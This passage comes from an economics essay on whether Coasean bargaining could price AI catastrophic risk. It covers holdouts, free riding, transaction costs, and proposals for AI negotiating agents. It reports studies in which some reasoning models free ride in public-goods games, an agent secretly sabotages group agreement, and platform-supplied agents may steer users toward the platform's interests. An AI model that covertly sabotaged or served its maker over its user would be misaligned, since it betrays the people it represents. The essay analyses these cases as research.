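The result depends on the stakes growing with the population. Suppose the developer in the example paid everyone $3 and then asked the people with low costs to give some of it back. To break even, it would need 50 cents per person, or $4 billion from 8 billion people. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, show that the amount a voluntary scheme can collect for a shared benefit grows only with the square root of the number of people. In this example, the developer could expect to get back at most about $71,000.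 A project whose shortfall stayed the same as the population grew could succeed, but here each additional person adds 50 cents to the shortfall.

Rob's firm knows how likely each valuation is. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a firm that supplies a good everyone shares, does not know these odds, and protects itself against the worst cases. If the good costs 50 cents per person, and 90 of 100 people value it at $1 while the rest value it at nothing, the firm supplies it with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

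The most questionable assumption is that people's valuations are independent. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, pointed out that people's opinions of a pollutant often rest on the same scientific findings, such as those on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Opinions of AI risk are surely correlated for the same reason. A mediator can then partly predict each person's report from everyone else's, which weakens that person's bargaining position. Pesendorfer proved that a large group can reach the efficient outcome in this way.

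His proof shows that a unanimity rule doesn't always fail, but the scheme behind it is hard to imagine in use. It compensates people with high costs only if everyone reports a high cost. Suppose that consent costs people either $1 or nothing, that the project earns 75 cents per person, and that every possible share of high-cost people is equally likely. To make up for the tiny chance of payment, the scheme would have to promise more than $2 billion to each of the 8 billion people. Most people would reasonably prefer to use their veto. When Pesendorfer required the scheme to balance its budget in every case, he found only that the chance of agreement stays above zero.

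### Experiments with a few sellers

Economists have mostly tested holdout in the laboratory with imaginary land. One buyer tries to assemble several plots, and each seller can block the project. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reviewed experiments in which the buyer could not force a sale. On average 9.8% of the assemblies failed, but the rate ranged from zero to 59.4%. Sellers often asked for more than their land was worth to them, and they earned more when they did.

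Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2011), in *The holdout problem and urban sprawl*, matched one buyer with between one and four sellers. The buyer earned less when there were more sellers. Charging for delay made players hold out less but left both sides poorer. The same group varied the bargaining rules in *A Laboratory Study of Holdout and Efficiency in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*. Holding out was common and usually profitable, yet nearly all deals closed when the players had several rounds to reach agreement.

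Contracts that bind only if every seller agrees also did well. DeSantis and colleagues describe an experiment by Kitchens and Roomets (2015) in which a buyer dealt with four sellers in turn and everyone knew all the valuations. If any seller walked away, the earlier contracts became void. Total gains differed by only 1.5% from a version in which the buyer could pay a fee to force a sale. This fits Miceli and Segerson's view that a right to cancel removes most of the holdout problem when valuations are public.

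Both buyers and sellers bluff. In *Who's holding out?*, Winn and McCarter (2018) found that participants lost 18.8% of the available surplus to delays and failed assemblies when there was neither competition nor compulsory purchase. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little. An AI developer that alone knew how much a system would earn would have the same reason to make a low first offer.

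These experiments are good evidence that people hold out for money, and that a small group with time to talk will often reach a deal anyway. They provide little evidence about Mailath and Postlewaite's problem, because each of four sellers has too much influence on the outcome. In the example with costs of $1 and $3, any given report out of four decides the outcome one time in eight. A failure rate near 10% in the laboratory is therefore compatible with almost certain failure among billions. The participants were also selling tokens worth a few dollars, and none of them would have refused every price. If each person had just a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing every offer the developer could afford, the chance of unanimous consent from 8 billion people would be about 1 in 3,000.

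### Ways around the veto

Governments can take land for a road without every owner's consent through compulsory purchase, which American law calls eminent domain, at a price that a court can review. Marchesiani and Nosal (2014), in *Private Takings*, examine the Supreme Court's decision in Kelo v. City of New London, which can be read as allowing a government to take private land for the benefit of a private developer. Applying this approach to AI would mean protecting the public's right with a liability rule instead of a property rule, so an AI developer would no longer need anyone's consent. Compulsory purchase did not save money in Winn and McCarter's experiment. Participants lost 19.4% of the surplus, partly because they spent money trying to influence the price and partly because some sellers had to give up land that they valued more than the buyer did.

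Majority rule also removes the individual veto. Bond and Eraslan (2005) study bargaining in which a group's vote binds all its members, as it can when a company renegotiates its debts. But creditors can read the voting rules before they lend, whereas nobody has agreed to let a majority of humanity sell their safety. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) finds that a large population can make efficient decisions about a shared good and balance the budget, because no individual's reported valuation can change the result. Groups that coordinate their reports can still block those decisions, which gives Bierbrauer and Hellwig a reason to favour voting.

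However, a majority vote gives each person equal weight, no matter how much they would lose. Suppose a developer would earn $2.50 per person from a risky project and offers everyone $2.25 to accept it. The risk costs 60% of people $1 each and the other 40% $10 each. The majority would vote to accept, although the average loss of $4.60 exceeds the developer's earnings per person. Those in the minority would each lose $7.75 after payment, without having consented.

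Competition between sellers is the only remedy for holdouts that preserves individual consent. A developer can build a shopping centre in another neighbourhood, so no owner can ask for too much. When Winn and McCarter gave their buyers a less valuable alternative site, failed assemblies almost disappeared and the loss fell to 10.1% of the surplus. An AI company can also move a data centre, but a risk of human extinction falls on everyone wherever the company builds, so it would still need everyone's consent.

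Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, proposes dividing the property right between the polluter and the residents. In his model a firm may pollute up to a certain level without permission, and any resident can veto more than that. Residents who hold the whole right have a reason to exaggerate their losses, while residents who hold none of it have a reason to understate them to pay less. A suitable division can make these motives offset each other, so that voluntary bargaining is efficient. Sometimes no division achieves this, and an arbitrator has to push people into the agreement slightly against their will.

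Neeman's proposal is the most promising of these replies because it keeps some bargaining. But people would have no say over risk below the permitted level, and when the danger is to everyone's life, that level is the main thing in dispute. The lawmaker would also need a fair idea of how strongly people dislike the risk, which is the information that bargaining was supposed to reveal. Giving developers the entire right would remove the vetoes, but then people would have to pay for their own safety, and each would do better by letting others pay.

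## Free riding when the public must pay

If developers are allowed to impose the risk, an equal share of the $10 billion safety measure would cost each person $1.25 and provide protection worth $10. But people who pay nothing would receive the same protection, so everyone has a reason to free ride and let others pay.

### Why one payment buys almost nothing

A reduction in catastrophic risk is a public good because its supplier cannot exclude anyone from it, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. A developer can restrict a chatbot to paying subscribers, but it cannot lower the chance of human extinction for them alone.

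Suppose people can buy safety in small amounts, with each dollar paying for one ten-billionth of the measure. Someone who contributes $1.25 gets back about a billionth of a dollar in personal safety. Their contribution produces $10 of total benefit for humanity, nearly all of which goes to other people. Anyone who cares only about their own safety will keep the money, whatever everyone else does.

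If the measure is all or nothing, a contribution changes the outcome only when the total would fall just short of $10 billion without it. With billions of contributors, that almost never happens.

A defender of Coase can answer that this arithmetic leaves out bargaining. People who foresee the problem could sign a contract requiring each of them to pay $1.25, and each would be $8.75 better off. If contracts cost nothing to write and enforce, they should sign one.

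### Choosing whether to take part

Such a contract also needs people to join voluntarily. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier accounts of the theorem had overlooked this requirement. They divided the process into two stages. First, each person decides independently whether to take part. Then those who joined bargain, as the Coase theorem assumes, and buy the good if it is worth the cost to them as a group. Those who stayed out pay nothing and enjoy whatever the others buy.

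Suppose a good costs $1.50 in total and is worth $1 to each of three people. One person would not buy it alone, but two would buy it together at 75 cents each, and three would at 50 cents each. The table shows what a person gains from each choice.

| Number of others who join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| One | $0.25 | $0 |
| Both | $0.50 | $1 |

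Full participation cannot last, because each of the three people would gain 50 cents by leaving the others to pay. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In one kind of equilibrium, exactly two people join. This is efficient because they buy the good, but all three would prefer to be the one who stays out, and nothing in the game determines who that is. In another equilibrium, nobody joins, because joining alone achieves nothing.

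People in identical positions who cannot coordinate may all behave in the same way, so suppose each joins with probability *p*. Joining brings an average gain of

0.50*p*² + 0.25 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5*p*.

Staying out pays $1 if both of the others join, which is worth *p*² on average. Joining and staying out are worth the same when *p* is 1/2. At least two people then join only half the time, and otherwise the group goes without something worth twice its cost. Half of the possible surplus is lost, even though everyone knows all the valuations and bargaining is free.

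Larger groups are less likely to succeed. If the good still costs half of what it is worth to the whole group, the same calculation gives a 13% chance of success with five people, 2.4% with seven and 0.35% with nine. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, lists this decline among Dixit and Olson's findings.

Dixit and Olson also found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. A group of three can tolerate a small cost of attending the meeting, because each of the two who join gains 25 cents. But if people choose at random whether to join, a cost of 5 cents cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30% at best, and above 6.25 cents nobody joins.

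When a good needs many contributors, each gains almost nothing from joining the smallest group willing to buy it. That group's surplus, its total benefit minus the price, cannot exceed one member's benefit, because otherwise a smaller group would be willing to buy the good. The $10 billion measure needs at least a billion contributors who value it at $10 each. If the price were slightly lower, they would share a surplus of less than $10, which is less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar each. The time it takes to read an invitation to join is worth more than that. Members of a larger group would each gain more, but any one of them could quit without stopping the purchase, so the group would shrink again.

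Allowing people to buy safety in small amounts does not solve the problem. In *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Saijo and Yamato (2008) studied procedures that charge people in proportion to how much they value a little more of the good. These procedures reach an efficient outcome if everyone takes part, but they proved that in many cases somebody prefers to stay out. Cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear. In one of their models, which has *n* identical people, a person who stays out saves a whole contribution and loses public goods worth only about 1/*n* of that contribution, which is practically nothing when *n* is 8 billion.

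### What people do in experiments

Real people free-ride less than these models predict. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers played Dixit and Olson's game. Voluntary participation kept the results short of full efficiency, but it reduced efficiency less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome.

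*Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (Hoffman and Spitzer 1986) reports still more encouraging results. The experiments extend a simpler game from Hoffman and Spitzer's earlier work. One player, the controller, chooses a row from a chart that sets everybody's earnings, and the others may pay for a different choice. On one chart, the controller could take $11 and leave the other player nothing, or choose a row that paid the controller $4 and the other player $10. The second row yields more in total, so the other player should offer the controller at least $7 to choose it.

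In groups of three, four, ten and twenty, 93% of 445 decisions produced the largest joint profit, according to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments on law and economics. The figure was 98% in groups of ten and twenty, and still 91% when players saw only their own earnings. Bargaining accounts for results like these, since in a similar experiment by Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee, none of 12 decisions reached the joint maximum when the players could not pay one another.

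This is good evidence against the idea that bargaining must fail in groups of more than a few people. But McAdams points out that the experimenters had already gathered the players in a room, offered them money and invited them to bargain. Outside the laboratory, people may never think of paying for a neighbour's restraint, and getting a large group together may be the main obstacle. People can also pretend not to care about meeting as a bargaining tactic. Hoffman and Spitzer's results therefore concern the second stage of Dixit and Olson's game, while free riding is a problem in the first. Hong and Lim did test the first stage, but even a large laboratory group is far smaller than the number of people who would have to pay for AI safety.

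Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging about whether large groups can bargain successfully. Deryugina and colleagues describe research on oil companies that drew from the same field and would all have gained from coordinating. Groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement. Groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and groups of more than twelve could not agree on anything. Besides free riding, the companies' private information about their holdings also contributed to these failures.

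Victims sometimes pay when there are few enough payers. A French state-owned mining company dumped salts into the Rhine, damaging farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. Deryugina and colleagues report that in 1972 four governments agreed to compensate the company for the profits it lost by dumping less. The Netherlands paid 34% of the cost, France 30%, and Germany and Switzerland the rest. The Dutch recalled their ambassador from France at one point, but the talks succeeded. Millions of people lived along the river, but only four governments had to agree, and each could collect its citizens' share through taxes.

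### Going back to the people who stayed out

The economist Akira Okada argues that Dixit and Olson's game ends too soon. If some people stay out and the result is inefficient, another deal would by definition make everyone better off. Nothing prevents the group from going back to the outsiders and offering that deal.

Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, illustrates this with four people who can contribute to a public good. Each starts with $10, and every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each ends up with $16. If one stays out, the other three still gain by contributing, but they end up with only $12 each while the free rider has $22. The four then have $58 in total, when they could have had $64. They can therefore agree that the free rider will contribute and that all four will split the additional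 $6 equally. The free rider ends up with $23.50 and the others with $13.50 each.

The outcome is now efficient, but the person who held back has earned $7.50 more than they would have by joining at the start. Okada proved that this gain need not lead everyone to hold back. In his model the talks proceed in rounds, and after each round there is a fixed chance that they stop for good. If that chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately and the agreement is efficient. Anyone who did stay out would join in the next round and gain nothing from the delay. In the published version, *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022), he adds that everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of a certain type, unless the talks stop first.

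Okada also cites an experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which groups of four could set up an institution to enforce contributions. Players were reluctant to go ahead if anyone stayed out, and all four took part in about three-quarters of the institutions that were set up. Insisting that everyone take part works well in a group of four, but among 8 billion people somebody will always stay out, so a public that insisted on it would never pay for any safety.

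Other work limits the reach of Okada's result. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, by Paltseva and Ellingsen, finds that contracting is efficient with two people, but that with more than two, free riding can make every plausible equilibrium inefficient. Their earlier paper, *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011), shows that this can happen even when suppliers can exclude people who have not paid. That matters because a defender of the theorem might dismiss Dixit and Olson's example by arguing that a good open to everybody lacks proper property rights.

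In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together the families do best with the high-quality cable, which leaves each a surplus of 8. But one family can refuse to contribute, wait for the other to lay a cable, and then bargain for access. The family that pays chooses the low-quality cable, because it must share the later gains with its neighbour. It ends up with a surplus of 5, while the family that waited gets 10, more than the 8 it would have had by contributing.

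Renegotiation cannot repair this, because the cheap cable has already been laid. It restores efficiency only if the parties can still change what they have done. A developer can add some AI safety measures later, such as a monitoring system, but once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, nobody can recall every copy. While the public renegotiates, it also continues to bear the risk it is trying to remove.

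The two sides also disagree about what it means to take part voluntarily. Ellingsen and Paltseva, like Dixit and Olson, assume that people can commit to ignoring offers for as long as they like. Okada assumes that outsiders can reconsider in every round. His assumption seems more realistic for a few governments whose diplomats will meet again next year. Ellingsen and Paltseva's is closer to the truth for 8 billion individuals, most of whom will never attend any round.

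### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract is meant to secure participation in advance. Each signatory agrees to pay, but only if enough others sign. The crowdfunding website Kickstarter collects money this way, although most backers are also buying a product that non-backers do not get.

For the $10 billion measure, a contract might charge each signatory $2.50 and take effect only at 4 billion signatures. Each signatory would then gain $7.50, compared with almost nothing if a billion people paid $10 each. Nobody would pay if too few people signed. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal compared fixed contributions with and without a refund for failed collections. They found that both rules have an equilibrium in which exactly as many people contribute as are needed.

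The refund means that no one wastes money on a failed contract, but people are still tempted to let others pay. A person's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 3,999,999,999 others sign. The chance of that is highest, at about 1 in 112,000, when everyone else is as likely to sign as not. Signing then has an expected benefit of less than a hundredth of a cent and an expected cost of $1.25. If people were less likely to sign than that, the contract would almost certainly fail, so signing would have no effect and the signer would pay nothing.

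The threshold is also hard to believe, because if only 3.9 billion people signed, they would all still gain from a new contract at $2.56 each. Anyone who expected a second offer would have less reason to accept the first.

An organiser could make every signature decisive by requiring all 8 billion people to sign. Nobody could then free ride, but everyone would have a veto, so the problems of holdouts and hidden valuations from the previous section would return. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay signatories a bonus if the contract fails. Signing a unanimous contract is then the better choice whatever others do, provided that everyone values the good at more than their share of the cost. But the organiser bears the risk of failure. With a bonus of one cent, a single refusal would cost the organiser nearly $80 million, and some people would not sign, including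 infants, people the organiser cannot reach and people who dismiss AI risk.

Time does not necessarily help a campaign that starts slowly. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that need a minimum number of participants, where people can wait to see who else commits. It finds that in large groups, success comes at once or never. A companion paper, *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), finds that as a group grows, the chance of success approaches either certainty or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction of members falls. A cause that needs only a few thousand activists out of a whole country may therefore do well. Political campaigns for AI regulation could be of this kind, but a collection that needs money from at least an eighth of humanity requires much broader participation.

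### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A single rich donor who values other people's safety as much as their own can avoid the free-rider problem. For this donor, every $1.25 spent on the measure brings $10 of benefit, so they don't need to wait for anyone else to sign.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, came close to this position in 2017. It gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it made the grant mainly for the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, more than for the work the money would fund.

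This was only loosely a Coasean bargain. The money was for general support, so Open Philanthropy bought a voice in decisions but no specific reduction in risk. The two sides never defined a level of safety, so a court could not have enforced one. The measure in the running example would cost more than 300 times as much. A donor known to pay for caution might also attract new projects seeking the same money.

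The influence proved hard to keep. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said that he had not been consistently candid with them, and did not cite a dispute over safety.

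More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been less careful without the grant, since Karnofsky may have influenced decisions that never became public. But the episode showed that a board seat gave little power over people who could take the company's staff elsewhere. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, more than 400 times what Open Philanthropy had paid.

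## The cost of reaching billions of people, and whether AI agents could remove it

Open Philanthropy was one donor dealing with one company, but a bargain that included the whole public would have to reach 8 billion people. Even those willing to pay for the $10 billion safety measure would first have to hear about it. The measure is worth $70 billion more than it costs, or $8.75 for each person alive, so the deal is not worth making if arranging it costs more than that per person.

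### What a deal with everyone would cost to arrange

Transaction costs fall into six kinds, and most of them grow with the number of people.

| Cost | What it would involve here | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the parties | Listing every living person once, with a way to contact them | With each person |
| Informing them | Explaining the measure, and what a 1 in 100,000 change in risk means, in every language | With each person |
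| Eliciting preferences | Learning what each person would pay or accept | With each person |
| Negotiating | Settling a price and a contract with the developer | Little if one body speaks for everyone, enormously if nobody does |
| Paying | Collecting a few dollars from each person, or sending it to them | With each person |
| Monitoring | Checking that the developer installs the measure and keeps using it | Hardly at all |

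Monitoring is cheap because one team of inspectors can work for everybody. A team that cost $80 million a year would cost each person a cent a year. People's time is the larger expense. If an hour of the average person's time is worth $5, the surplus is gone once people have spent an average of an hour and three-quarters reading about the measure, making up their minds and paying.

One deal might fit within that limit, but developers make many decisions that affect safety. A measure a tenth as large, costing $1 billion and worth $1 to each person, would leave 87.5 cents per person for arranging the deal, or about ten minutes of each person's time.

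The limit also depends on who holds the right. If the public has to pay, an organiser can leave out people who are expensive to reach. Two billion people would value the $10 billion measure at $20 billion, so they could buy it by themselves and spend up to $5 each on arranging the purchase. If a developer needs everyone's permission, it has to reach everyone. The useful AI system would earn $12.50 per person, and people would accept it for $10 each, which leaves only $2.50 per person, or half an hour of time, for arranging the deal.

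If the public held the right to safety and a deal cost too much to arrange, the developer would install the $10 billion measure without contacting anyone. High transaction costs are therefore a reason to choose carefully who holds the right at the start, since nobody is likely to trade it afterwards.

### How many people real bargains have included

Nobody records Coasean bargains systematically, but the environmental cases that Deryugina and colleagues collected give some idea of what people have managed. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, for well above the market price after health concerns about fly ash from its coal-fired power plant, and all 221 residents left. The French mineral water company Vittel signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers near its spring so that they would use less fertiliser. In California, the Nature Conservancy, a conservation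 charity, used an auction to pay 33 rice farmers to flood 10,000 acres for migrating birds.

A single organisation coordinated each of these deals, and the Vittel and rice deals did not need everyone to take part. Vittel gained from each farmer who signed, even though some never did. The farmers tried to form a union and failed, and those who held back lost bargaining power as their neighbours signed. Permission to risk everyone's death requires everyone's consent, so even 7.9 billion signatures would be useless without the rest.

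When many victims had to pay, a government usually collected the money. The city council of Santa Maria, California, taxed people who lived near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and paid the owner to close it. Deryugina and colleagues found that most of the substantial bargains relied on a government or an environmental group to act for a large population. A charity can raise money without forcing anyone to pay, but it can spend only what its donors choose to give.

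The law mattered even where no judge ruled. With one exception, the polluters who paid appeared to be avoiding a court order, and in Cheshire the town's lawyers had threatened to sue. Finland spent a decade trying to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia and achieved nothing, partly because contracts were hard to write and enforce there. These cases are good evidence that representatives can bargain over an externality, but they provide little evidence about bargaining among individuals on a global scale, since the world has about 36 million times as many people as Cheshire had.

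### Collecting societies and class actions

Wernick argues in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* that transaction costs are "an engineering problem" once people have clear rights. He writes mainly about personal data, but he would also make AI companies answer directly to the people their models harm. Intermediaries, standard terms and class actions would spare those people from negotiating one by one.

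His best example is the collecting society, which licenses many songwriters' work to radio stations for a standard fee and shares out the money. This works for music because a station can drop a song if the writer refuses to license it, and a court can stop a station that does not pay. Extinction risk affects everyone, so nobody can exempt the people who refuse it or exclude the people who do not pay to reduce it.

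In many American class actions, a settlement binds every class member who does not opt out, so lawyers do not need each person's signature. Treating silence as agreement would remove most of the cost of obtaining consent. But a class action needs a legal claim, and American courts are reluctant to treat risk itself as harm.

In Amchem Products v. Windsor (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement that covered people who had breathed asbestos but were not yet ill. These people needed a fund that would last for decades, while people who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, so the same representatives could not speak for both. The Court also doubted that any notice could adequately inform people who did not know they had been exposed. Almost everyone alive would be in a similar position with AI risk, and most of them live beyond the reach of American courts.

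### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, gives the most ambitious answer. Krier wrote it in a personal capacity while leading the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind. He argues that Coase's theorem has had little practical use because people could not easily find one another, state their terms and commit to a deal. AI agents could do all of this for them. His proposal has five main parts.

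1. Personal agents. Each person has an AI agent that learns their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child on your street has asthma, a delivery truck's agent sees a higher price for driving there, and either pays it or takes another route.
2. Bargaining clubs. Homeowners who face a building project privately enter the least they would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and all the members are paid at a common price.
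3. Self-assessed taxes. Someone who claims that their property is worth $10 million, in order to block a project, pays tax on $10 million. The idea follows the economist Arnold Harberger.
4. Compensation for vetoes. A coalition that blocks a project reimburses everyone who would have benefited from it.
5. Instant coalitions. The agents of 10,000 residents band together in a fraction of a second and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

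Krier's proposal still relies on the state. Courts and democratic politics would decide who initially holds which rights, and the state would enforce contracts. Governments or charities might pay for poorer people's agents. He would also have some community questions settled by equal votes instead of money.

### What agents could make cheaper

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, because agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months.

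Early evidence supports this for small trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling an AI model what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting them again. The median item cost $12, close to the $10 at stake for each person in the running example. If an agent could handle each person's part in the safety deal for 10 cents, the total cost would be $800 million, about 1% of the $70 billion surplus.

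AI agents can also bargain when one side has private information. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did. However, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns bargains in which both sides have private information, and here only the buyer did.

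AI agents can agree often and still make poor deals. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time, but they lost an average of 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that AI negotiators accepted most offers. A person might want an agent that sometimes refuses.

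Better models will probably fix many of these mistakes, and human bargaining also has faults. In *Behind the Screens*, Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) repeated Hoffman and Spitzer's two-person experiments and found that people made efficient decisions 22.5 percentage points less often by online chat than face to face. Rothschild makes the fair point in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that critics should compare agents with the people they would replace, not with a perfect negotiator.

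Some of the problems that AI agents create may not disappear as models improve. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion, which employers already face because job applications are so easy to send, and of companies making their prices harder to compare. They also expect one person to pose as many people. If a developer paid $12 to everyone who consented to a risk, someone could collect another $12 for each person they invented. Scanning people's irises could prevent this, but only if nearly everyone took part.

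Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform supplies, which may steer users towards the platform's interests. This is a particular problem for AI risk because the companies that build the best agents are also the ones whose risks would be negotiated. Someone might ask an agent how much to charge for accepting a risk from the company that built it. Users might not notice poor advice. When Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model, the model sold the same items for $2.68 less on average and paid $2.45 more for them, yet those employees thought their deals were just as fair.

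### Holdouts and hidden valuations with perfect agents

Even if engineers solved all of these problems and every person had a loyal agent that bargained perfectly at no cost, the incentives that defeat large bargains would remain. A loyal agent would have the same reasons to hold out, bluff or free ride as the person it serves.

Krier's bargaining club is meant to stop people from inflating their prices. Suppose again that consent costs half the people $1 and the other half $3, and that the project earns $2.50 per person. The club's common price weakens the motive to inflate, because someone with a low cost gains nothing by claiming $3 if other people have already asked for it. But a club that wants everyone's consent has to charge $3 a head, and the developer will refuse. If the club charges $2.25, the developer will accept, but half the members will lose 75 cents each. In a voluntary club,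 those members would leave and keep their vetoes. This is Mailath and Postlewaite's problem again, and faster communication does not affect it.

A self-assessed tax works better for a house than for a share in a global decision. Suppose a person names a price *p* for consent, receives it if the project goes ahead, and pays a tax of *t* times *p* in any case. If consent costs this person *c* and the project goes ahead with probability *q*, their average gain is

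*q*(*p* − *c*) − *tp* = (*q* − *t*)*p* − *qc*.

A homeowner who asks for too much deters buyers, so *q* falls as *p* rises, and a well-chosen tax rate can make naming the true value the owner's best choice. Among 8 billion people, one person's price has almost no effect on *q*, so no tax rate gives that person a reason to name their true cost. If the rate is below *q*, they do best by naming the highest price allowed, and if it is above *q*, by naming zero. If the two are equal, every price is equally good for them.

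The tax would also fall on people who are sincerely afraid. Someone who wanted $1,000 to accept the risk would have to pay every year for the right to refuse, and someone living on $3 a day could not afford to. People who wanted to avoid the tax would never join the scheme voluntarily, so some authority would have to impose it.

Requiring people who veto a project to compensate everyone else for the lost benefits would discourage holdouts. If 1,000 people blocked a project that would have brought everyone else $20 billion, each would owe $20 million. But this would also silence people with genuine objections. It reverses the entitlement, because people who were supposed to have a right to safety would have to buy it. Somebody would also have to estimate the lost benefits, and a developer that alone knew what its system could do would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

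The closest experiment to a holdout problem among AI agents had only five parties. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate over projects that needed four votes out of five, while one agent secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others could not be sure whether a refusal was sabotage or an honest demand, the same difficulty a developer has with holdouts. Agreement rates ranged from 41.5% to 99.5%, depending on the model. But in the group with the highest rate, 67.8% of the agreements gave some party less than its stated minimum.

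Over repeated games, the agents learned to identify the saboteur, but this raised agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers told them how to use the information. Agreement still depended heavily on the voting rule, because the saboteur could have blocked the project every time if it had needed all five votes.

### Free riding by loyal agents

Krier says that instant coalitions would solve the collective action problem, but speed helps only people who want to join. An agent that serves only its user's interests will decline to contribute, just as a self-interested user would. Dixit and Olson's result does not depend on how long it takes to join a coalition. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that automate jobs and so reduce one another's sales. It finds that agreements among many such companies break down because of incentives, "even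 with costless negotiation".

Agents could still help by following a shared signal, as Krier also suggests. In Dixit and Olson's example of three people, any two will buy the good, but nothing determines who stays out. A program could pick two people by lot. Each of them gains 25 cents by joining and nothing by refusing, while the third gains $1. Before the draw, each person can expect an average of 50 cents, as much as if all three always joined, so the draw removes the whole loss without compulsion.

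The method is much more fragile for the $10 billion safety measure. The program would have to pick just enough people to pay for it, about a billion, because in a larger group a member could quit and the purchase would still go ahead. One lost connection, or one person who valued the measure at only $9, would then stop the purchase.

Binding contracts do not remove this difficulty, although agents may be good at making them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents write contracts that a computer enforced, and found that these could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) suggests that agents could put down deposits that they would lose if they left an agreement. A deposit discourages members from leaving but gives outsiders no reason to join. The same work warns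 that a coalition of agents may be efficient for its members but act as a cartel towards everyone else.

Experiments show that some AI models free ride and others do not. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game in which each received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token given made the group better off but the giver worse off. They counted a player as a free rider if it gave five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, free rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. Four models without such reasoning never free rode, and neither did one version of o3-mini, although it also reasons.

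These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had no instructions about whose interests to serve. Later models may contribute more. But an agent that gives away its user's money for the public good is not the loyal advocate that Krier describes. If developers or a government programmed every agent to contribute, the contribution would in effect be a tax.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that 253 people had designed, but each involved only two sides, so the number of negotiations is little evidence of whether large groups can agree. OpenAI's agents coordinated in large numbers before the Hugging Face break-in, but they were working towards similar goals. A bargain over safety has to work among people who would each prefer somebody else to pay.

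### Krier's exclusion of catastrophic risk

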